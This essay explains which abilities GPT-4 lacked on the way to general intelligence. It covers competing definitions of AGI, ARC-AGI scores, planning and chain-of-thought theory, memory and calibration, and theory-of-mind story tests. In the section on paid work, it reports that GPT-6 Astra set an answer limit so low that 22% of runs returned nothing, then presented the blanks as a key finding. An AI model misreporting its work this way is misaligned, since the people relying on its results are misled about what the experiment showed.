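# From GPT-4 to general intelligence: which capabilities were missing and which still are

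## What GPT-4 was and what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers had argued about the idea for decades, mostly in the abstract, before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 did well enough on tests written for people that researchers turned to arguing about which abilities it still lacked and whether a larger model of the same kind would have them.

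OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's abilities were uneven. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. It also reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. Yet it ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for school pupils. OpenAI acknowledged on its web page for the model that GPT-4 sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence elsewhere. Much of this unevenness came from how OpenAI built the model.

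### How a language model of 2023 worked

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets these weights. A program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The value of −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The weights come to reflect whatever regularities help predict text, without anyone entering rules of grammar, law or arithmetic.

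OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer. This made the model better at following instructions but added little to its exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model did as well on average before fine-tuning as after it. GPT-4's exam performance therefore came almost entirely from learning to predict text, which is one reason more pretraining looked like a plausible route to general intelligence.

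To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the slightly longer text, until it produces a token that marks the end. It cannot go back and delete. Nor does it have a private place to work something out, beyond the fixed amount of calculation behind each token, so a problem that needs ten steps goes better if the model writes the steps down. Users could ask for this, and OpenAI did so in its own test of grade-school mathematics, where GPT-4 got 92% right. (That figure needs some caution, since OpenAI had put part of the test's training problems into the pretraining text.)

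GPT-4's weights stayed fixed after training. Its knowledge mostly stopped at September 2021, and OpenAI stated that the model did not learn from experience. Any other information it used had to fit in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, which held about 8,000 tokens in the standard version. GPT-4 seemed to remember a chat only because the chat program sent the earlier messages back to it with each new one. When a conversation grew longer than the window, the model could no longer use the earliest part. Each new conversation began with the same weights and an empty window, so GPT-4 could repeat a mistake that a user had corrected the day before.

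### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, are trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer, without being asked to. During training, the model attempts many problems, largely in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. As training continues, the chains of thought grow longer and come to include checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. GPT-4 was also fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, but it was rewarded for answers that people liked rather than for correct ones. Bigger pretraining runs were not enough to produce the ability tested by ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Models with pretraining alone still did poorly on it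 in March 2026, though they were far more advanced than GPT-4. The leading reasoning models now score 98.5%, according to *Results*, the score table published by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model a goal and a list of commands, such as opening a file or running code. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next step. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent can keep what it learns only in its context or in notes and files. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, played an unfamiliar maze game in such a loop. It first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved,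 and used another small program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

### Three ways to define AGI

Many definitions of general intelligence are based on the range of a system's cognitive abilities. Google's is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) objects that such company definitions do not specify which human they mean: the best at each task, one picked at random, or an average of everybody. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is more exact. It uses a well-educated adult as the standard, specifies tasks for separate abilities grouped into ten areas, and gives a percentage score. It leaves out motor skills and economically valuable specialised know-how, so a high score would not directly predict how much work AI could take over.

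OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts have often used a similar concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These definitions describe something that matters to nearly everyone and that can, in principle, be observed. But as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, the charter's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. This vagueness has had commercial consequences. *Pathways to AGI* cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the term to $100 billion, at a time when their agreement limited Microsoft's claim on any AGI that OpenAI built.

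In 2019 François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He rejects task performance as the measure because a system may do well at a task after vast practice at it, so its performance is little evidence of how it would handle a new one. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

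GPT-6 Astra shows how differently a single system can rate under these standards. ARC-AGI-3 consists of novel turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. In spring 2026 the best models scored barely above zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. At its highest effort setting it scored slightly lower, but used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. By the standard of learning new skills, Astra looks close to AGI, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and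 deterministic.

The same model looks much further from general intelligence if the standard is paid work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave it tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but its work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models under test. Newer models have also fallen short. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, but that same month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is a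 single small employer with unusual work, so its results cannot stand for the whole economy, but they do show that learning a game quickly does not guarantee sound judgment in a job.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about AI, considered range of abilities in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked whether Anthropic's newest model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answered "almost". He adds that his definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

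More evidence about the systems would not remove this disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the leading definitions and concludes that they describe three different quantities, not rival estimates of one. Aguilera Briones tested the definitions against the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. He did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the details are open to challenge, but the Astra results support the same conclusion.

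### The objection that there is nothing to measure

Some critics question the concept of general intelligence itself, whichever definition is used. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "intelligence" is ill-defined even in humans, with roots in race science and in the belief that a single number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. She also separates three things that researchers mean by "generalization". The first is that a system works on data held back from its training. The second is that one algorithm suits many kinds of data, although each system built with it remains specialised. The third, which researchers may hope for, is that an algorithm learns as flexibly as people do. Bender argues that researchers have passed off very large datasets and long lists of subtasks as evidence of the third. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman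 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general either.

Bender's objection to single numbers is persuasive, since an average of GPT-4's bar exam score and its Codeforces rank would not describe anything the model could do. She is less persuasive when she says that the technologies people group together as AI are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. That is true of chess programs and protein models, but GPT-4 took all of its exams with one set of weights and no specific training for them. Her argument still allows narrower questions, such as whether a model correctly predicts what a misinformed person will do or can finish a project that takes a week, because these don't assume that "intelligence" is a quantity. The names of these narrower abilities deserve the same suspicion, since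 each may cover several different skills.

### Theory of mind and long-term agency

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe, want and intend, and to use that understanding. A teacher needs it to find the false belief behind a pupil's wrong answer, and anyone who receives a vague request needs it to decide what the other person meant. It seemed necessary for generality because so much human work involves dealing with people that a system without it would fail in many fields, even if it knew a lot about each. Some definitions of AGI come close to requiring it. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions in 2023 and, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, counted knowing when to ask a human for clarification among the prerequisites of generality. They held that physical skills add to generality but are not required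 for it.

Long-term agency is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and a long time, noticing and repairing mistakes. The words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter already imply it, because a system that needs a person to choose every next step is a tool for that person's work. Repairing mistakes matters as much as getting each step right. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, its chance of success over 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In many kinds of work, people make errors more often than that and still finish long projects because they catch most of them. GPT-4 had little ability to catch its errors because it had a short context window and no lasting memory.

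### Having an ability, showing it reliably and using it

Disputes about what AI can do often conflate three questions. One is whether a model has an ability at all. A clear success is strong evidence that it does, provided that the answer was not in its training data. OpenAI found a minority of the exam problems in GPT-4's training data, so it also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because the test conditions may have caused it. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With the same weights, its best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves.

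A model can have an ability without showing it reliably. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, so it could solve some such problems but could not be relied on to solve any particular one. An average score can also obscure which tasks a model fails. Hong and colleagues suspect that their 65% came from the easier requirements, since the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run.

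Whether people use the ability in real work depends on reliability and on other factors such as cost, trust and how easily the task can be separated from the rest of the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three tests built from realistic professional tasks and found the tasks so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over an entire profession. Epoch's researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The human designer still handles more demanding graphics, where Fable crammed in too much for the reader to follow.

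## Lists of GPT-4's missing abilities drawn up in 2023

Microsoft researchers began testing GPT-4 in 2022, before its release. In March 2023 they published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which called the model an early but incomplete version of AGI. Most of the paper describes GPT-4's successes, such as writing a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers and working out what misinformed characters in stories would believe. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, and his colleagues also listed what they thought the model lacked.

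"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" lists abilities that GPT-4 lacked, including planning, conceptual leaps, long-term memory, continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended) and calibrated confidence (being only as sure of an answer as one's record of being right justifies). It also calls for a model that adapts to individual users, is more consistent and easier to inspect, avoids human-like fallacies, and depends less on the exact wording of a question. The number of items gives little idea of how far GPT-4 was from general intelligence, because other abilities may depend on memory and planning, and consistency may follow from better reasoning.

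### A sum and a poem that needed planning

In a talk at MIT, Bubeck illustrated GPT-4's lack of planning with two failures, which the computer scientist Cal Newport later described in an essay on language models and planning. In one, GPT-4 was given the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and had to change a single number on the left so that the total became 106.

The total of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 must rise by 14. Each unit added to the 4 raises it by 7, so changing the 4 to a 6 gives exactly 14. Each unit added to the 7 raises the total by 4, and each unit added to either 8 raises it by 8. Since 14 is not a multiple of 4 or 8, the only whole-number answer is 7 × 6 + 8 × 8. People find it by trying a few changes in their heads and discarding those that fail. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. If it opens its reply by naming the number to change, it has to pick that number before writing out any trials.

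In a 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast, Bubeck described how GPT-4 tends to justify such mistakes after making them. On a similar puzzle, it picked a digit more or less at random, and its mistake then became "part of its truth". GPT-4 went on to defend the wrong digit because, once that digit was in the context, a defence of it was a likely continuation.

Poor arithmetic could also explain the failure, and Bubeck told his MIT audience that GPT-4's arithmetic was unreliable. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) reports that the model could not reliably add or multiply even when it had picked the numbers itself, at random from a given range to guard against memorised sums. But Bubeck also said that GPT-4 calculated more accurately when asked to write out each step. This suggests that the model's arithmetic and planning were both bad because it attempted too much before writing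 anything down.

The other failure was a poem whose last line had to be the first line in reverse. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". Its mistake was choosing a first line that makes no sense in reverse. A poet would start with a line that does, such as "Night follows day", which becomes "Day follows night", and then write the middle. I find the poem weaker evidence than the sum, because GPT-4 did reverse the line correctly and may just have given too little weight to the requirement that the last line make sense.

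The April 2023 essay *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* gives a cleaner example. GPT-4 had to choose, on the first try, three numbers that form a prime when written side by side. It chose 2, 3 and 7 and wrote that 237 is prime, although 237 = 3 × 79. A person would have tested a few candidates before answering.

### The argument from fixed computation per token

GPT-4 is a transformer, a type of network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, and only the next layer can build on the results. A longer question therefore adds parallel calculation but no successive steps. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, but a model with 100 layers, for example, could perform at most 100 layers of successive calculation before giving a one-token answer, whether the question was what 2 + 2 equals or which move wins a game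 of chess.

Writing out the work removes this limit. If the model writes 49 tokens of working and then a one-token answer, the calculation can run through 50 × 100 = 5,000 layers in sequence. But the last layer's output reaches the next pass only as the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits.

Theorists have made the argument precise. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from proofs that standard transformers which answer at once cannot solve some surprisingly simple problems. One is checking whether two points in a network are connected. Another is simulating a finite-state machine, which is like following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps, where each position depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a few intermediate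 tokens help only slightly. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, however, a transformer can recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can. (This rests on widely believed but unproved conjectures about which problems are hard.)

A transformer can solve more problems when it writes out more intermediate steps. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), *T* written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, explains that the proofs typically use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory contents.

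These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so they don't predict the input length at which GPT-4 would fail. But the effect does appear in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% after researchers trained it to answer without them. The 2026 study itself found that writing out steps helped only on problems that are inherently serial.

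The argument is therefore strong for answers given immediately, without written intermediate steps. It is much weaker as a reason to think that a transformer can never plan, because the same theory shows that a transformer with room to write out intermediate steps can carry out any procedure. But the theorems only establish that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

### Whether predicting text teaches a model to plan

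*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) examines that possibility. It begins with the more familiar worry that small errors accumulate over a long answer. This assumes that nothing corrects errors along the way, though a program that checked the output and backtracked could. It also assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well, and Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task for which that is false.

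The task uses a network in which several paths lead out from a central starting point, only one of them to the goal. The model receives a list of all the links, the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. An easy solution is to trace the links back from the goal to the start and reverse the result. In ordinary training, however, the model is given the correct answer up to each token it predicts. Once it has the first point after the start, it can find each later one by looking up the next link, without using the goal.

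Training therefore rewards a shortcut. Only the choice of the first point requires looking ahead, and training gives the model very little guidance on that choice. Given a new network, the trained model can only guess the first point, so with five paths it is right one time in five. Two different architectures failed in this way. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the earlier part of the answer, solved the problem in some settings.

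If GPT-4's planning failures had this cause, checking and backtracking would not fix them, because the model would never have learned to make the plan. But the experiment uses one artificial task, and human text contains plenty of written-out planning that a model can learn from. I take the experiment as proof that predicting text can fail to teach planning, but as only weak evidence about GPT-4.

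### Memory, confidence and OpenAI's own list

Bubeck thought memory and learning mattered most. He told Microsoft Research that if GPT-4 had both, he would call it AGI in the full sense, though he expected others to disagree. GPT-4 kept nothing from one session to the next, so anyone who taught it to use a new software tool had to explain the tool again in each new session. OpenAI could retrain the model, but that was a slow and expensive way to teach it one fact. A longer context window would not carry lessons over between sessions. The longest window OpenAI offered, with limited access, held 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages.

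Bubeck distinguished two kinds of hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts. In the first, GPT-4 added something to a summary that was not in the source text. A second copy of the model could spot this by comparing the two, and he expected the problem to be solved soon. In the second, there was no text to compare the answer with. For example, when his team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, GPT-4 named gate C2 instead of B3. Bubeck did not know how to fix such errors, or whether they were fatal for language models.

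OpenAI published its own list of limits, which overlaps heavily with Microsoft's. Besides making reasoning errors and being unable to learn from experience, GPT-4 invented facts, accepted obviously false statements from users, wrote code with security holes, and failed to double-check work when it was likely to be wrong. OpenAI offered few explanations for these limits, but it did measure the model's confidence. On a test of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated. For instance, about 80% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were correct. Fine-tuning made calibration considerably worse, so at least part of the problem came from this later training, and a larger model would not necessarily be free of it.

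OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the curve *L* = *aCᵇ* + *c* to these smaller models, where *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the error that no amount of computing removes. Particular abilities were harder to predict, and a forecast of prediction error could not show which items on a list of gaps would disappear. For example, on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

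Bubeck was undecided about scaling. He noted that larger language models had gained abilities such as translating and explaining jokes without being trained specifically for them, and thought that predicting text might be a perfectly good way to produce intelligence. But he thought generating text one token at a time was too limiting, and that a model would need a somewhat different system to plan and revisit its mistakes. He also saw a fundamental limit on discovering new facts, and suggested getting past it by connecting the model to a simulator during training so that it could run its own experiments.

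### Objections to Microsoft's paper

Critics attacked the claim of early general intelligence more than the list of gaps. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, the scientist Gary Marcus argued that nobody could test the claim because OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, and an impressive answer might have been in that data. He added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, which would soon make new test questions unreliable. He also thought the claim was too vague to disprove, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI.

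Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 that it described as more powerful than the public one. In a New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies turning the research format into publicity. He pointed out that the paper's approach is, according to its own introduction, subjective and informal. *Position* (2024), a paper from a major machine-learning conference, extends the criticism to claims based on the internal workings of language models. Their internal representations correlate with facts about the outside world, but so do those of much simpler models, and nobody takes this as a sign that the simpler models have human-like intelligence.

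Bubeck's team had tried to avoid the problem of training data by inventing odd tasks. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, then deleted the code for the horn and asked it to put the horn back, which it did. I think this is good evidence against simple copying. It does not answer the complaint about hand-picked examples, because striking successes cannot show how often the model succeeds. For example, Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", partly because it had outscored every human user of a website on mock Amazon interviews, but OpenAI had placed it below the 5th percentile in programming contests.

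The secrecy about GPT-4's training data casts less doubt on its reported failures than on its reported successes. If the training data had included the answer to the sum, GPT-4 would have been more likely to get it right, so contamination cannot explain that failure. But the failures were hand-picked too, and a different prompt might have avoided some of them.

### A second list, from November 2023

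An online essay from November 2023 was more pessimistic about scaling. It listed the gaps between GPT-4 and the human mind and separated those that engineering would soon fix from those that resulted from the architecture or the training.

The first group of missing abilities was mainly sensory. GPT-4 did not hear speech directly. A separate model turned it into text, losing tone, emphasis and accent, and another program read the replies aloud. GPT-4's reading was also indirect, because tokens hide the letters that matter for spelling and rhyme. The author believed that developers usually trained the vision component partly on its own and attached it afterwards, which would prevent a model from examining a picture more closely. For GPT-4 this was a guess, because OpenAI had withheld information about the model. The author expected these limits largely to disappear once larger models were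 trained on text, sound and images together.

The author thought GPT-4's most fundamental gap was probably its lack of slow, deliberate thought, which the author attributed to the fixed number of processing steps per token. The clearest symptom was unreliable counting. Its inability to learn while solving a problem was almost as fundamental. People who struggle with a hard problem often find a new way to represent it and remember it for later, but GPT-4 had to rely on the representations it formed in training. The author argued that retraining would not help much, because the model would need many similar problems with solutions, whereas a person can learn a lot from one.

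The essay also listed compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. It cited theories that the human cortex devotes most of its capacity to modelling how objects and their parts fit together. GPT-4 instead learned statistical relations between words, which the essay used to explain why it needed so much data and why small changes in wording could alter its answers. This is the least convincing mechanism on the list. Bubeck described an experiment in which a network trained only on systems of equations with three variables failed on systems with four, while a network trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia could handle four and five. The broader training data had improved extrapolation without any built-in mechanism for combining parts.

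Lastly, GPT-4 had never acted in the world. It had learned about cause and effect only from text, and it received no feedback when a belief turned out to be false. The author blamed this for its hallucinations and its inability to pursue a goal robustly. Both the diagnosis and the remedy, learning through interaction, resemble Bubeck's, although the author stressed that this remedy would mean giving up text, which is plentiful and easy to obtain.

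The author concluded from this that making GPT-4 bigger would not lead to AGI. A larger version would have the same strengths and weaknesses, though the strengths would hide the weaknesses a little better. Each increase in size would help less, because more of the remaining tasks would require the abilities that GPT-4 fundamentally lacked. The author also treated the companies' continued scaling as evidence that these gaps were hard to close. That inference seems weak to me, because companies would also keep scaling if scaling still worked.

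### Whether tools and written notes would be enough

Readers of the essay replied that most of the gaps were already closing. Developers were adding slow thought by having models write step by step, keep scratchpads, or call themselves repeatedly as a tool. Training on images, sound, video and records of robot movements would give models senses and some physical understanding. Companies could also use conversations with users in the next round of training, though this was a slow way to update a model.

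The author answered that these methods existed but did not work yet. Each time a model writes down its thinking, it compresses a rich internal state into a few words, and the next step can build only on those words. Existing systems that learned from experience worked only on formal problems whose solutions a program could check.

Newport went further in 2024 and wrote that language models would never truly plan, however large they became, because they are incapable of "recurrence or iteration". He expected progress from combining them with separate planning programs. One of his readers pointed out that the model does loop, because each token goes back into the input, and that a surrounding program could add memory or let the model backtrack by deleting recent tokens. The theorems about written steps support the reader's view of what is possible in principle, but they do not show whether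 text is an efficient medium for thought or whether anyone knew how to train a model to use it well.

The table sets out the main gaps on the two lists.

| Gap | Listed by | Proposed mechanism | Expected fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and slow thought | Both | Fixed computation per token; no way to revise | Microsoft: a different system for generating text. Essay: none in sight. Its readers: scratchpads and repeated calls |
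| Long-term memory | Microsoft | Each session starts afresh | An added memory |
| Learning from experience | Both | Weights fixed after training | Microsoft: the ability to learn after training. Essay: a way to learn a lot from one problem. Its readers: frequent retraining |
| Calibrated confidence and hallucination | Both | Fine-tuning reduces calibration (OpenAI); no feedback from the world (essay) | A second copy to check summaries; no known fix for other facts |
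| Integrated senses | Essay | Separate models for speech and vision | Larger models trained on all media together |
| Compositionality | Essay | Learns relations between words, not parts of things | None in sight |
| Discovery and interaction with the world | Both | Learns from existing text, without acting | Experiments in a simulator; training through interaction |

The essay was published in a hurry because of a rumour. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, relayed a Reuters report that researchers had alerted OpenAI's board to a secret project called Q* shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post, an anonymous source said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not verify this.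 GPT-4 had already scored 92% on problems of that kind, so the news was important only if the method was new, and the source did not explain it.

It still changed the essay's conclusion. In the draft, the author had called AGI unlikely within a few years, but in the published version admitted that nobody knew. The author wrote that if Q* provided slow thought, or learning during problem solving, the next GPT might match a competent human in many fields.

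## Theory of mind in story tests

Neither of the 2023 lists counted theory of mind among GPT-4's gaps. Microsoft's researchers wrote that the model "has a very advanced level of theory of mind". Others argued that language models had no such ability and were only repeating the pattern of well-known tests. Most of the evidence on both sides came from stories a few sentences long, of a kind psychologists first wrote for young children.

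### The false-belief task

A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. In the best-known version, from 1985, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The tester asks where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

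As controls, the tester also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets either question wrong has lost track of the story, so their answer about Sally is weak evidence about their theory of mind.

A record of where the marble has been is enough to answer the control questions. The question about Sally also requires a record of what each character has seen. When Sally puts the marble in the basket, both characters' entries are "basket". When Anne moves it, her entry changes to "box", but Sally's stays the same because she is out of the room. The answer comes from Sally's entry, even though the person answering knows it is out of date. Asking where Anne thinks Sally will look is harder because it requires a further entry for what Anne knows about what Sally saw.

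Someone could still say "basket" without keeping such a record, by always naming the first location or by assuming that characters in these stories are always wrong. A true-belief story, in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, exposes both shortcuts because they still give "basket" when the right answer is "box".

Another version, the unexpected-contents task, uses a misleading label. A bag contains popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and reads the label without looking inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

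### Kosinski's tests

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave both kinds of story to a series of OpenAI's models. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that the first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the tasks and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. Nobody had built theory of mind into these models, and Kosinski suggested that it was a by-product of learning to predict text, because human writing often describes people with different beliefs.

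After criticism from reviewers, he rewrote the tasks and added controls. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023; journal publication 2024), used 40 new tasks. Each had a false-belief story, three true-belief versions of it, and a copy of all four with the two objects or places swapped. For each of the eight stories, the model had to complete one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief. It solved the task only if all 16 answers were right.

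GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the rate at which six-year-olds solve ordinary false-belief tasks. Each task required 16 correct answers, so if its errors were independent, GPT-4 got about 98% of the individual answers right (0.98^16 is about 0.72). The comparison with children is loose, because studies of children usually score more leniently.

The controls affected GPT-3.5, an older model, far more than GPT-4. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 had solved 90% of the original tasks, but its score fell to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories and to 20% when he added the true-belief versions. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Shortcuts therefore seem to explain most of GPT-3.5's early success, but not most of GPT-4's.

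Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which states only that the bag is full of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would tell a friend about a bag of popcorn. Once it had read that the bag was mislabeled as chocolate and that Sam did not look inside, it predicted that Sam would describe a bag of chocolate instead. Throughout the story, it predicted that Sam would find popcorn on opening the bag. A model that tracks the facts and the character's belief separately would be expected to make these predictions.

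### Small changes that reversed the answer

In February 2023, the same month that Kosinski first posted his results, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman released *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and wrote four slightly altered versions of each. In seven of the eight, the character should have known the truth. In the other, Sam could neither read the label nor see into the bag, so she had no reason to expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 wrongly predicted a false belief in all eight.

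When the bag was transparent, the model gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and still 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, and the model gave a 99% probability that Mark himself believed the cat was in the basket. An accidental extra space in the transparent-bag story also changed which snack the model expected Sam to love eating.

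Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of 40 tasks, and that a few failures cannot show that an ability is absent. The model might have failed because it did not understand transparency, for example. Kosinski's own controls included a version in which a cousin phones Sam and tells her about the popcorn. GPT-4 answered it correctly 99.6% of the time, so at least one of Ullman's alterations was no longer a problem for the newer model.

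In a larger study the same year, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested whether Ullman's failures were typical. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They gave 15 models six sets of social-reasoning questions, including 183 questions based on Kosinski's stories, true-belief versions of those stories and Ullman's alterations. The best models got nearly everything right on some sets, but on stories about social blunders, the best model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Models tended to do better on older sets, perhaps because they had seen them in training or because researchers write harder questions as models improve.

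### One altered story, step by step

In Shapira's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time on stories with a transparent container. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed these stories a few words at a time to find out why.

In one story, a transparent container in a freezer is full of ice cream, but its label says "jam". Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves ice cream or jam. Anna can see the ice cream, so that must be what pleased her. GPT-4 chose the correct food in only about 20% of its answers to stories like this. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the model favoured the food on the label, which would be the right answer if the container were opaque.

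| Version of the story | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The story adds that anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. The longer text alone doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-4 got 27% right when Anna recognises the label and 90% when she recognises the contents, although the two versions are almost identical. GPT-4 had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it. Once the story included that fact, GPT-4 could usually work out what Anna loved eating. GPT-3.5 still got only 54% right, so it must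 have had other problems too.

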